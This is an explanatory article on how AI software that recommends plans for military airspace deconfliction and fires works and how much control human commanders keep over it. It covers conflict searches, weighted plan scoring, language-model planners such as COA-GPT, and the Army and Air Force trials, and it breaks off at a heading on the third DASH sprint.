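# Human control of AI systems that recommend plans for military airspace and fires

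## What is airspace and fires coordination, and what does an AI recommender add?

Airspace and fires coordination is the work a military headquarters does to keep its own aircraft, drones and projectiles from hitting one another while each still reaches its target. "Fires" means the use of artillery, rockets, missiles, air strikes or non-explosive means such as jamming against a target. Keeping aircraft, drones and projectiles apart in space or time is called deconfliction. Staff officers do most of it by hand, with digital maps, radios and chat. Armed forces are now testing and fielding software that takes over part of the job. Given a target, the software works out which weapon could hit it, what is flying in the way and how to clear a path, then proposes a plan. The armed forces say a human commander still decides. How much is left for the commander to decide depends on what the staff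 used to do between the request and the shot.

### Why the air over a division is crowded

A howitzer shell fired at a target twenty kilometres away can climb several kilometres, and rockets go higher. Helicopters and small drones fly low, larger drones circle above them, and jets wait higher still for strike requests. Their bombs fall through every layer below. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024) therefore lists surface fires alongside aircraft as users of the airspace. According to ALSSA, which writes procedures shared by the US armed services, airmen and ground forces once needed to talk only when army or marine operations reached higher altitudes, which was rare. Artillery, waiting strike aircraft and large numbers of drones now fill the same space.

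The obvious failure is a collision or a shell hitting a helicopter. A force's air defences may also shoot down its own aircraft. NATO points out that crews of visually aimed weapons have only moments to decide whether to shoot, and electronic identification is not reliable enough to use alone. Airliners may be flying in the same airspace. But a headquarters can also fail by being too careful. If it closes a large block of airspace every time a battery fires, its aircraft cannot operate and the enemy launcher escapes. If it restricts its air defenders too tightly, enemy aircraft get through. Under NATO doctrine, the joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, decides how much risk is acceptable.

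Planning ahead removes some of the difficulty. Before the US 3rd Infantry Division attacked from Kuwait into Iraq in 2003, it required everyone who wanted to fly or fire in its area, including mortar units, to arrange access with the division. Its after-action report, hosted by StrategyPage (2024), describes a plan to set formal airspace measures at least 48 hours ahead, which isn't possible for a target that appears the same day.

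### One request for fire, step by step

A US division coordinates airspace and fires in its joint air-ground integration centre, which is part of the command post. Officers of the 82nd Airborne Division, who taught the idea to eight headquarters from four countries in 2023 and 2024, call it "a seating arrangement" in the Field Artillery Association's *JAGIC*. Army specialists in artillery, airspace, aviation, air defence and intelligence sit within reach of an Air Force team, the air support operations center, which directs the aircraft supporting the division. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Airspace as a Weapon*, a 2024 US Army handbook, traces the arrangement to needs that emerged in Iraq in 2007 and to studies that began in 2009; the arrangement entered doctrine in 2014.

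Suppose that a drone crew spots an enemy rocket launcher under some trees, 25 kilometres beyond the front.

The crew's report reaches the division's intelligence cell, where a field artillery intelligence officer decides whether the launcher is a target. The officer works from tables that the commander has already approved. They list which targets are worth attacking, how certain the sighting must be, which weapon to use, and what effect to aim for. The tables put into practice the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired result that guides subordinates when there is no time to ask.

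A coordination measure is a line, zone, altitude or time window that permits or restricts flight or fire. To see which measures a mission would touch, the artillery staff plot the launcher, the possible firing positions and the paths between them.

**Clearance of fires** is the check, made before firing, that a mission will not endanger friendly forces or break any restriction. Operations staff confirm that no patrol is near the launcher. Army airspace staff look for helicopters and drones along the shell's or rocket's path, and the Air Force team looks for jets. Staff lawyers also have a say, because higher headquarters may forbid certain targets. If a friendly drone is circling in the path, someone has to move it, wait for it to leave, or find another way to attack.

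**The choice of weapon.** The artillery staff compare the weapons that are in range, loaded and free. This choice and the airspace clearance depend on each other, because a rocket needs different airspace from a bomb and changing the weapon can undo a finished clearance. In practice the staff work on both at once, calling across the room, rather than clearing the airspace first.

The centre's chief and the division's chief of operations approve the mission if it falls within the commander's guidance. Otherwise, it goes up to whoever holds engagement authority, the power to order an attack on that target.

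The division's artillery headquarters passes the mission to a battery, which calculates its aim and fires. Afterwards, the airspace staff reopen the airspace and the drone crew reports what happened.

The division commander may take no part in this on the day. The commander makes decisions in advance at a board that approves targets, and the centre "executes the decisions already made by the commander", according to the Field Artillery Association article. The centre's staff handle the next 24 hours, while a separate group plans the period from 24 to 96 hours out. Most of the centre's staff were never in the planning meetings, so they depend on a good handover. Even without software, the officer who approves a mission is mostly checking it against choices that somebody else made a day or more earlier. Any comparison with a machine needs to account for the fact that the commander doesn't weigh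 each shot afresh in the manual process.

Long-range artillery belonging to the corps, the next formation up, often has to fire from inside the division's area, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned states that the division's centre must clear those missions too. Brigades, one level below the division, have small airspace cells that pass on requests but lack the people and equipment to control airspace themselves.

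### The main coordination measures

NATO sorts coordination measures into seven families, some of which concern only ships or airfields. The measures below come up most often in a land battle. The US Army handbook defines the first three, and NATO doctrine defines the rest. The examples, including their heights and times, are invented.

| Measure | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating altitude | Marks the height at which one controlling body hands over to another | With the altitude at 10,000 feet, a helicopter at 300 feet deals with the division and a jet at 25,000 feet with Air Force controllers |
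| Fire support coordination line | Beyond it, attackers coordinate with every affected commander; short of it, with the commander who drew it | The line follows a river, and a pilot who wants to bomb a bridge on the near side needs the land commander's staff to agree |
| Coordinated fire line | Beyond it, ground weapons may fire within the headquarters' boundaries without further coordination on the ground | The line follows a road ahead of the infantry, and a battery may shell a mortar team past the road without asking them |
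| Restricted operating zone | Limits who may use a block of air | A tanker aircraft circles in a box that other aircraft keep out of |
| Slow aviation assets flight route | Gives army aircraft a lane near the front | Helicopters carrying wounded soldiers follow a valley to the rear |
| Time slot | Restrains some users for a set period, then lapses by itself | Helicopters avoid the valley from 14:00 to 14:10 while the guns fire |
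| Weapons free zone | Lets air defenders fire at anything not positively identified as friendly | Defenders of an ammunition depot may shoot down a friendly drone whose identification signal has failed |

A coordinated fire line lets a battery fire without asking the troops on the ground, but the battery must still coordinate use of the airspace its shells will cross. An officer who forgets this could fire through a helicopter route. Allies also disagree on some measures. France attached a reservation to NATO's text, warning that helicopter formations could be at risk if drones share their low-level routes.

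Land commanders approve the measures that govern ground fire. The airspace control authority, the officer responsible for the whole airspace system, approves those that govern flight and publishes the full set in an airspace control order. During a fight, the authority can let subordinate controllers agree on changes with the affected users before the order is updated.

### Agreed zones or live tracking

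All these measures are forms of procedural control, in which everyone receives the zones and times beforehand and keeps to them. Under positive control, a controller tracks and identifies each aircraft by radar or other electronic means and can give it instructions at any moment. The U.S. Air Force considers positive control better at preventing accidents but says it requires more resources. It recommends procedural control for thinly used airspace and for places that positive control does not cover.

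That advice doesn't fit a division at war well. The airspace above it is busy, yet the Air Force team in its command post provides only procedural control, according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned; a different unit, the control and reporting center, can provide positive control as well. Part of the reason is that nobody can radio a new heading to an artillery shell, so the staff have to reserve its path in advance. Positive control is also fragile because it needs working radar and unbroken communications, which an enemy will jam. NATO requires every positive system to have a procedural backup.

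Procedural control takes time. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Joint Airspace Management*, a staff college paper by the Canadian officer Raven (2022), describes the steps. An unplanned target requires new measures, which a person has to devise from the weapon's trajectory, the positions of friendly troops, the enemy's air defences and what each aircraft can do. Someone then has to tell every affected user, usually by voice. No aircraft may move into position and nobody may release a weapon until that is finished. Raven grants that the method is simple but thinks it is too slow for a war against a well-equipped enemy. The paper argues for buying software and gives no figures for how long these steps take.

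### What a recommender is

A course of action is one possible plan for a mission, setting out who does what, where, when and with what. A recommender is software that proposes or ranks courses of action for a person to accept, change or reject. For the launcher under the trees, it might offer two plans. In one, a rocket battery fires in four minutes, after a friendly drone shifts its orbit five kilometres west. In the other, a jet drops a bomb in eleven minutes and nothing else has to move. The software can work out both plans faster than a room full of people can, but its ranking reflects a judgement about what matters most. If the drone is watching a bridge the commander cares about, the faster plan may be the worse one, and the software will rank it lower only if someone has entered that information.

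Recommenders for this work include the Realtime Airspace Management Suite and an earlier program called ASTARTE, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran and for which Raytheon wrote the software. The 505th Command and Control Wing's *Air Force, Army Battle Labs work with DARPA on ASTARTE* describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Soldiers and airmen played the staff of a division's integration centre and used the software in combat scenarios that mixed simulated data with live data from a flying exercise. The software combined several data streams into one picture of the air over the division and made recommendations for fires. The developers had worked on showing users how the system arrived at its courses of action, and DARPA's program manager said that participants understood it better than in earlier tests and relied less on their older systems. This is encouraging,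 but the account comes from the wing's public affairs office and gives no figures for speed or mistakes, and users who rely less on the older systems also have less to check the new one against.

A recommender does more than software that only detects targets, but less than an autonomous weapon. A detector marks a shape in a drone's video as a probable rocket launcher and leaves people to decide what to do. A recommender suggests what to do about the launcher but does not fire. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

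A single product can be a recommender on one setting and something else on another. *Extending CA with AI COAs for Wargaming* (Runde, Godin and Blais, 2021) sketched an assistant for the US Marines who coordinate fires, with settings that would let it monitor, give advice, or act with full autonomy within set limits. The paper is a design study based on a literature review and observation of a training exercise, so it cannot show how such an assistant would perform. It also raised a doubt about whether such assistants would help, because past some point more information may overload people and make their decisions worse.

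### In the loop and on the loop

Two phrases dominate public discussion of such systems. With a person "in the loop", the system acts only if that person approves (approval by consent), while with a person "on the loop", it acts unless someone stops it in time (approval by veto). Raven proposes something close to approval by veto for airspace. Software would generate the zones and send them straight to aircrews by data link, and people would step in only in exceptional cases.

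The labels describe what happens if the person does nothing, not how much the person can change. Two recommenders could both have a person in the loop, yet one might show a single plan with buttons to accept or refuse it while the launcher's crew is already packing up. The other might let the officer redraw the rocket's path, swap the weapon, or see which plans the software discarded and why. An officer on the loop with ten minutes and full power to edit the plan could well have more control than the one who can only accept or refuse.

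## How does the software arrive at a recommended plan?

How much an officer can usefully change in a plan depends partly on how the software built it. Some programs use geometry to find paths that don't cross. Others score the possible plans and rank them. The newest use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to draft a plan from written doctrine and the commander's intent. One product may combine several of these methods on a single mission.

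### Finding conflicts in space and time

A conflict search represents each flight or shot as a volume of air occupied for a period. A drone watching a bridge might be a cylinder between 8,000 and 9,000 feet from 14:00 to 15:00. A rocket is a curved tube that lasts a minute or two. The two conflict only if they overlap on the map, in altitude and in time, so both can go ahead if they are separated in any one of these.

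Checking one pair takes a computer almost no time, but the number of pairs grows quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Joint Airspace Management and Deconfliction (JASMAD)* (2009) describes a conflict search that engineers tried out on a file of 717 airspaces, which make 256,686 possible pairs. They saved time by running the cheap tests first:

1. Compare the altitude bands, and drop the pair if they share no height.
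2. Compare the active times, and drop the pair if they are never active together.
3. Draw a simple box around each shape, and drop the pair if the boxes don't touch.
4. For the pairs that remain, compare the exact outlines edge by edge.

An early version of the program ran for several minutes without finishing. Drawing a separate box around each leg of a long corridor cut the time to about 81 seconds. The engineers then had the program work out a leg's exact outline only when its box touched another box, which reduced the time for the whole file to less than five seconds.

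Some of the engineers' choices affected safety as well as speed. The program approximated circles as polygons. If a polygon's corners sit on the circle, thin slices of the circle lie outside its edges, and the search can miss a conflict there. The engineers moved the corners outward until the polygon enclosed the whole circle, accepting some false alarms. They also reported that the program left no safety margin between airspaces and did not yet distinguish height above the ground from height above sea level. A helicopter 500 feet above a 3,000-foot ridge is level with a drone at 3,500 feet above sea level, but a program that compares 500 with 3,500 will not detect the conflict. The engineers planned to fix the altitude error in a later version.

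The safety margin is harder to set, because somebody has to decide how close is too close. Gerasch (2000), in *Four-Dimensional Airspace Deconfliction*, a report for the US research organisation MITRE, tried to adapt civil air traffic software for urgent military strikes. Civil separation rules proved too restrictive, and the military had none of its own. Gerasch suggested that the margin might depend on the type of aircraft and weapon. A wide margin blocks shots that would have been safe, while a narrow one relies on every aircraft keeping to its planned position.

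The same report argued for comparing actual routes instead of closing whole corridors. Two aircraft at positions *a*(*t*) and *b*(*t*) conflict if the distance between them, |*a*(*t*) − *b*(*t*)|, falls below the minimum *d* at any time *t*. A rocket can then cross a corridor while the helicopter inside it is still ten kilometres away. This method uses airspace far more efficiently, but the software needs everyone's route, including those some units would rather keep secret. It also puts a helicopter at risk if it runs late, whereas a closed corridor would have protected it.

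### From a conflict to a way around it

Once the software finds a conflict, it can change somebody's route, altitude or timing. In the earlier example of the launcher under the trees, it could move the drone's orbit five kilometres west or hold the rocket until the drone leaves. Changing the drone's altitude might not help, since a rocket passes through many altitudes on its way up and down. Any change may create another conflict, so the software has to search again.

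Finding a new route is a familiar problem in civil aviation. Thompson, Xu and Wei (2023) plan flights for urban air traffic with A*, a standard route-finding method. A* builds routes in steps, each time extending the one with the lowest sum of its score so far and the estimated score for the rest of the way. Their method then reserves a series of airspace volumes along the route and checks them against no-fly zones and other users' reservations. The score can be distance, but a military planner could also add exposure to enemy missiles, and would then have to decide how many extra kilometres to fly to avoid a given amount of danger.

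ASTARTE, the DARPA program that soldiers and airmen tried at Nellis, plans routes through the airspace over an army division. In late 2022, it worked with the Army's existing airspace planning software in a demonstration at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, that used a simulated battle. According to DARPA (2023), the Army software sent ASTARTE a start point, an end point, an altitude range and a time, and ASTARTE returned a complete flight path through or around the coordination measures. It could also produce complex alternatives within seconds. DARPA published no error rate.

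The person who fills in the request limits which plans the software can recommend. If a planner enters a ceiling of 1,000 feet out of habit, the software will not offer a safer route at 3,000 feet, and the officer who approves the result may never learn that one existed.

Defence Industries' *RTX's Raytheon demonstrates critical software system to improve decision making* (2025), a notice from the manufacturer, describes a later version of ASTARTE that also predicts how users will occupy the airspace and generates courses of action. Raytheon had shown it working with several command systems at Project Convergence Capstone 5, a large Army experiment. Forecasts let staff plan before requests arrive, but a route chosen to avoid predicted traffic may be unsafe if the prediction is wrong.

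### What the Army timed in July 2026

The Realtime Airspace Management Suite, or RAMS, is a set of applications from several companies that the US Army's 4th Infantry Division has helped develop since 2025. It puts coordination measures, planned fires, troop positions, flight corridors and timelines on one screen and calculates where they clash. The division used it at the next Project Convergence experiment, at Fort Irwin in California. *When Seconds Count* (Ballew, 2026) reported that deconfliction took under five minutes with RAMS, compared with more than 45 minutes for a well-trained cell without it.

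Faster conflict searches alone can't account for that saving, since a search already took seconds in 2009. The staff presumably used to spend most of the 45 minutes finding out where everyone was and getting them to move, and a shared live picture shortens both tasks. If so, the time saved depends on the quality of that picture, which an enemy can degrade by jamming the network.

The Army published the time saved but not how often the software was right. Ballew does not say how many missions the division ran, how many real conflicts the software missed, how many clearances were wrong, or how much of the five minutes people spent checking the result. A short demonstration can show that a tool is fast, but it takes many more missions to learn how safe it is. Suppose such a system misses a dangerous conflict in one mission out of every 1,000. A division that fires 500 missions a day would have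 a miss about every two days, yet a trial of 20 missions would have a 98% chance of showing none.

It is also unclear what the reported times measure. The Washington Times (2025) visited the same division in December 2025 as it tested Next Generation Command and Control, the wider Army system that RAMS runs within. The newspaper reported that checking the airspace, the ground troops and the weapon had previously taken up to 20 minutes, and the officer in charge of the division's integration centre said this had dropped from minutes to seconds. That cannot be the same task as the one cut from 45 minutes to five, and neither account defines when the timing starts or stops. The division's new artillery software also could not calculate all the required firing missions in that test, so some missions could not go ahead through the new system however quickly the staff cleared the airspace.

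Drones may be another gap, since Ballew lists them among the planned additions to RAMS, along with "launched effects" (small drones and similar devices that aircraft or vehicles release). Breaking Defense reported that an Army request to industry asked for airspace software that would include drones and loitering munitions, which circle before they attack. These users crowd the lower airspace most, so a saving measured without them might not hold once they are added.

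The Army plans to replace its older airspace software with RAMS, so the missing figures will matter well beyond one division.

### How limits and weights choose the winner

A conflict search may leave several safe plans, and something has to choose between them. A common method has two steps. The software first removes every plan that breaks a hard limit, such as a weapon's maximum range or a ban on flying over a hospital. It then scores the remaining plans on each thing that matters, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

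Total = (weight for delay × delay) + (weight for aircraft risk × aircraft risk) + (weight for civilian risk × civilian risk)

In the invented example below, lower scores are better, and the software recommends the plan with the lowest total. The weights are in the same order as in the formula, and the recommended plan for each set of weights is in bold.

| Plan | Delay | Risk to own aircraft | Risk to civilians | Total with weights 3, 1, 1 | Total with weights 2, 3, 1 | Total with weights 1, 2, 2 |
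|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 3 | **15** | 25 | 20 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 3 | 23 | **21** | 16 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 1 | 29 | 22 | **13** |

The plans and the facts about them are the same in all three cases. A headquarters that cares most about speed gets plan A, one that cares most about its aircraft gets B, and one that puts more weight on both kinds of risk gets C.

Adding a hard limit that rejects any plan with an aircraft risk above 4 eliminates Plan A. Under the same weights that favoured A, the software now recommends B, by 23 to 29. A commander who sees only the final list would not know that a much faster plan had been available. Whoever set the weights and limits has shaped the decision before the commander sees it. That person might be the commander, but might also be a staff officer who set them for last week's operation or a programmer who needed a default value.

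A ranked list can also hide how close two plans are, unless the software displays the totals. With the middle set of weights, B beats C by a single point, and raising the weight on civilian risk from 1 to 2 would put C first. Adding up the scores also lets a plan's strengths offset a serious fault. With the weights that favour speed, plan A's civilian risk could rise from 3 to 10 and it would still win, by 22 to 23. A hard limit on civilian risk would prevent that, but it would reject a plan just over the limit and accept one just under it, even though the estimates are rarely precise enough to justify the distinction.

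Software can score each plan by running it in a simulation. The Army's AI Course of Action Recommender, a prototype that C4ISRNET described in 2021, let soldiers set their objectives and priorities and then tested different actions in a simulated ground battle. It drew a graph comparing the results with the commander's original plan. Its developers said it had found improvements to commanders' plans, but those improvements were measured only within the simulation. The simulation covered only land combat, and the chief engineer said that realistic models of cyberattack and jamming were very hard to build. A cyberattack could halt a whole operation, but this happens so rarely that the team considered representing cyberattacks as a reduction in units' combat power or range. That would change the average result but never show the commander a halted operation.

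DARPA's *SBIR*, a 2025 call for proposals from small businesses, asked for simplified models that could score a course of action 100,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a day of fighting would take less than a second. The models would minimise a "loss function", a number that measures how far a plan falls short of its objectives, much like the totals in the table. Fast scoring would let staff consider options they would otherwise have no time to work out. It would also give the weights more influence over which plans people see, because software might score 10,000 plans and display only three.

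### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Matching weapons to targets becomes much harder when planners must divide the same aircraft among hundreds of targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how the US military plans a day of air strikes. The planning takes 72 hours and has several overlapping stages, and the study considers which of them software could take over.

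| Stage | Hours before the flying day | Proposed role for software |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | None; the study leaves this stage out |
| Target selection | 60 to 36 | Keep one current target list for every headquarters |
| Choice of weapons | Between 48 and 18 | Collect the facts on weapons, aircraft and crews, while people choose |
| Allocation of aircraft | Between 48 and 18 | Build the schedule for people to review |
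| Writing the orders | 18 to 12 | Fill in call signs, radio frequencies, refuelling and airspace measures for people to review |

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think allocation is the task best suited to software, because parcel companies solve a similar problem every day. Air bases correspond to warehouses, weapons to parcels and targets to addresses. Allocation now takes 12 to 18 hours. They think software could produce a schedule in minutes, which people could review and revise in a few hours. They doubt that software could reliably choose weapons or plan a mission's tactics, and would leave both to experienced officers.

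Software might help most with late changes to the target list, which locks 36 hours before the flying day. Adding a target after that can mean taking aircraft, tankers and escorts from other missions, which then need replacements of their own. Staff can rarely work through all those consequences in time. According to a firsthand account, this frustrated General Tommy Franks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Software could work through the changes and offer several ways to make room for the new target.

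All of this is a proposal, since no such system exists for the whole cycle. The parcel comparison is also limited, because a delivery company mostly trades distance against time and doesn't have to plan for attacks on its vans. An air schedule trades delay against the lives of aircrew and civilians, so its weights need much more scrutiny than a delivery company's.

One paper describes access to data as a bigger obstacle than writing the software. In one of its examples, a target needs four long-range missiles, and a squadron has two free pilots and two aircraft that can each carry two of the missiles. But unless the database records whether those pilots are currently qualified to use that missile, someone has to contact the squadron and ask. A blank entry is a problem when the software treats qualification as a hard limit. If it reads the blank as "not qualified", it rejects a plan that might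 have worked, and if it reads it as "qualified", it may recommend a plan that the squadron cannot fly. Ground units have the same gap in their data. The 4th Infantry Division's commander showed The Washington Times a scrap of cardboard in a vehicle on which soldiers had written the status of everything in their unit.

Old data can be dangerous even when the schedule is perfect. Headquarters now pass target lists as spreadsheets and slides, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that someone working from an old copy could plan a strike on a place that has since been added to the no-strike list. A shared list would reduce that risk, though an error in it would reach everyone at once.

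### Plans drafted by a language model

Weights and limits work well when staff can put their aims into numbers. Commanders usually express them in sentences, and this is where language models come in. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, built a planning assistant at the US Army's research laboratory around GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. It worked as follows:

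1. The researchers gave the model standing instructions and a few sentences of doctrine, which listed forms of attack and defence.
2. The user supplied the mission, a description of the terrain, and the type and position of every unit on both sides.
3. The model wrote a plan with a name, a short justification and one order for each friendly unit. It could order a unit to advance to a point and fight whatever it met, or to attack a particular enemy unit.
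4. Other software drew the plan on a map, the user typed corrections, and the model wrote a new version.
5. Once the user approved the plan, a simulation played it out.

The model wrote its first plans within seconds. Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river and capture an objective. They generated five plans with each version of the assistant and ran each plan ten times. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert on average and beat earlier AI systems that had needed long training.

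Those results overstate the model's ability. The researchers gave the same two pieces of feedback on each plan they revised. The second told the model to split most of its force into two groups and send them at the enemy's artillery, so a person supplied much of the final tactics. The scoring also favored the model. A plan gained ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge, and lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed, so trading one unit for one left the score unchanged. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. A commander who cared more about casualties would have penalized those losses more heavily, which would have lowered its score relative to the others. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that it lost more units because it gave each one a single order at the start, while the human player could react throughout.

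The test also left out most of the work of a division's integration centre. The enemy held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol, the scoring did not account for civilians, and the doctrine in the prompt did not cover clearance of fires or airspace coordination.

In July 2026, the laboratory took a newer version of COA-GPT to the Project Convergence experiment at Fort Irwin. The program's manager described communicating intent clearly to machines, across a team of soldiers and systems, as a major scientific hurdle. Leaders could now convey their intent by drawing on a shared map. A sketch can be clearer than a paragraph when a commander wants a unit to go around the north side of a particular hill. Researchers can also swap the assistant's components, including its AI, without rebuilding the rest. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate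 battlefield planning* (2026) gives no results from the trial, including whether the drawings led to better plans.

Newer models still leave a lot out. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. Each model read the documents for ten invented crises and wrote a brief on each, and an AI judge graded the briefs against 1,257 requirements written by experts. The best model met 62% of them. Across 16 of the models, briefs included 58% of the points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that a planner would have to infer. About six failures in ten were omissions. The researchers did not test human planners on the same task, so the scores do not show whether a staff would do better. Omissions are a particular problem for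 whoever approves the plan, because a brief that leaves out important points may contain no visible error.

One remedy is to have a language model draft the plan and other software check it. In *IFPV* (2026), several AI agents turned a commander's intent into detailed actions, and a simulated opponent then tested the plan. Mission success was 19.4% higher than when a language model wrote the plan in a single step, and average cost was 41.7% lower. This approach suits airspace well. A language model might suggest firing a rocket at 14:04 and moving a drone west. A conflict search could then check whether the two paths stay apart, but it would miss a helicopter that nobody had entered into the system.

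### Which methods can show their reasons

Software can explain the result of a conflict search almost completely. It can identify the two users in conflict and show where and when their airspace volumes overlap, and an officer can check this with a map and a clock. But the explanation does not show whether a reported position was ten minutes old. The 505th Command and Control Wing quoted DARPA's program manager, who was pleased that users at Nellis understood ASTARTE better, but someone can understand a route planner perfectly and still not know that its data are out of date.

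A weighted sum can be just as open if the designer chooses to display every score, weight and total, along with the plans the software removed and the limit each one broke. Users learn less when the scores come from a simulation, because they can see that plan A scored 6 for aircraft risk but not necessarily why. The Course of Action Recommender let users watch a recording of the simulated battle and decide whether they believed it, which could expose obvious errors such as tanks crossing a deep river. The developers hoped that a later version would pick out the critical moments automatically.

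Programs that learn by trial and error are much harder to question. One of the systems that Goecks and Waytowich compared with COA-GPT had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Such training produces a large set of numbers that turn a situation into a move. It doesn't produce rules that an officer could read, so the officer can study how the program behaves but can't ask it to explain a move.

A language model can always produce a reason for the plan it recommends, and the reason will usually sound sensible. But the model generates its explanation the same way it generates the plan, and the stated reason may have had no effect on the choice. If the plan fails to account for a village, the justification will probably omit the village too. COA-GPT's format helps a little by listing each unit's order separately from the justification, so a reader can compare the two. A better test is to change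 one fact and run the model again. If the stated reason for avoiding a bridge is enemy artillery, a planner can delete the artillery and see whether the route changes. Because a language model's answers can vary between runs, the planner would need to repeat the test several times, which uses some of the time the software was meant to save.

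## How good are the plans?

Most of the public figures on the quality of machine-made plans come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. In the third sprint, in September 2025, evaluators judged 97% of one tool's plans viable, against 48% of the plans that military personnel made by hand. A viable plan is, roughly, one that the available forces could carry out with the weapons, time and weather they have. The software probably did beat those people at those problems, but the Air Force has not published a comparison with an experienced staff doing its usual work.

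### How the sprints worked

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025). Thirteen of them belong to battle management, the job of directing forces during a fight. Each of the first three sprints focused on one of these thirteen decisions. The examples below are invented and return to the enemy rocket launcher under the trees.

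| Sprint | What the software had to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Propose actions to take towards something on the battlefield | Strike the launcher, jam its radio, or keep watching it |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Rank the weapons that could carry out an action | A jet with a guided bomb first, a rocket battery second |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a full plan around the chosen weapon | A route for the jet, a tanker to refuel it and a jamming aircraft, with times for each |

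Each sprint lasted two weeks. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to targets, first worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools, which gave the Air Force a baseline. Software developers watched them, wrote tools to help them and tested these in further simulations, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) describes. The later battles were similar but not identical to the first.

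This design favours the software somewhat. By the final runs, the battle managers had more practice, and the developers knew what kind of battle was coming. If some crews had repeated the exercise without software, the Air Force could have seen how much of the gain came from practice. But Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that hosts the sprints, told DefenseScoop that the squadron wanted to prove "simply that the process was better", not that one company's tool beat another's.

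### DASH 1 and errors "on par"

Four companies and a team of military programmers built tools for US and Canadian battle managers in the first sprint. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports initial results from Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team in charge. People working with the software made decisions seven times faster on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. "Machine answer errors were on par with human error," Cannon said.

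That could mean that the software has the same error rate as a crew or that it makes the same number of errors, and Cannon gave neither figure. If a crew proposes 20 solutions and gets two wrong, software that proposes 60 would get six wrong at the same error rate. If it made the same number of errors, it would get only two wrong, and its error rate would be a third of the crew's.

It is also unclear how much of the extra output people dealt with. Cannon said the software responded to twice as many problems, but Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that the tools doubled the number of problems people could address. If the software proposed answers that no battle manager had time to read, only Cannon's account is correct.

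### DASH 2 and the 400-fold speed-up

In the second sprint, battle managers choosing a weapon had to consider its range, the target, the weather, the risk to civilians and which friendly forces were free. A hard problem might need two weapons on two aircraft, a surveillance aircraft and a data link between them. Six companies and one military team wrote software that read each request and returned a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

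Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the sprints, told reporters that staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned this into a 400-fold difference by comparing plans per second:

- Staff: 960 seconds ÷ 3 plans = one plan every 320 seconds
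- Software: 10 plans ÷ 8 seconds = 1.25 plans every second
- Ratio: 1.25 × 320 = 400

This method counts extra plans as extra speed. A commander who needs only one good plan gets a list in eight seconds instead of 16 minutes, which is 120 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations "sixteen-fold faster". He did not explain why his figure was lower. One sixteenth of 16 minutes is one minute, so he may have included the time people spent reading the list and choosing, or used another baseline. One battle manager remembered the manual process taking about ten minutes.

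Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 solutions per problem. Reviewing 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take a battle manager almost 17 hours, so the crew has to rely on whatever the software ranks highest. Ohlund said that the tools ranked their options by the commander's intent and the changing situation. The Air Force did not publish how often the top few options were sound, which would be the most useful score.

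It did publish one validity score. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. The repair was simple, but this means that one fault accounted for about two thirds of the tool's bad recommendations. An officer may feel safer with ten options to choose from, though all ten could contain the same mistake.

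The official account described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", but Claude told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both statements can be true, because people also make plans that don't work. Neither Claude nor the official account gave the human error rate for this sprint, so "on par" could describe a good result or a poor one.

Claude's example of a bad plan was an infrared-guided weapon proposed for a cloudy day, when cloud can block its view of the target. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes him attributing such mistakes partly to the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks. Finney gave DefenseScoop another reason, which was that in some experiments the Air Force had not provided any weather variables, which a person would have considered automatically.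 Better software would not have helped much in those experiments because it would still have lacked the weather data. A plan with the wrong seeker looks the same on the screen as a plan with the right one, so an officer has to know both the weapon and the forecast to spot the problem.

The battle managers had limitations too. Several said they found the simulation's Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities challenging. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of sending a surveillance aircraft to investigate something, even though a satellite might do it without putting a crew at risk. A tool is useful if it suggests the satellite, even when some of its other suggestions are wrong.

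### DASH 3: 97% against 48%

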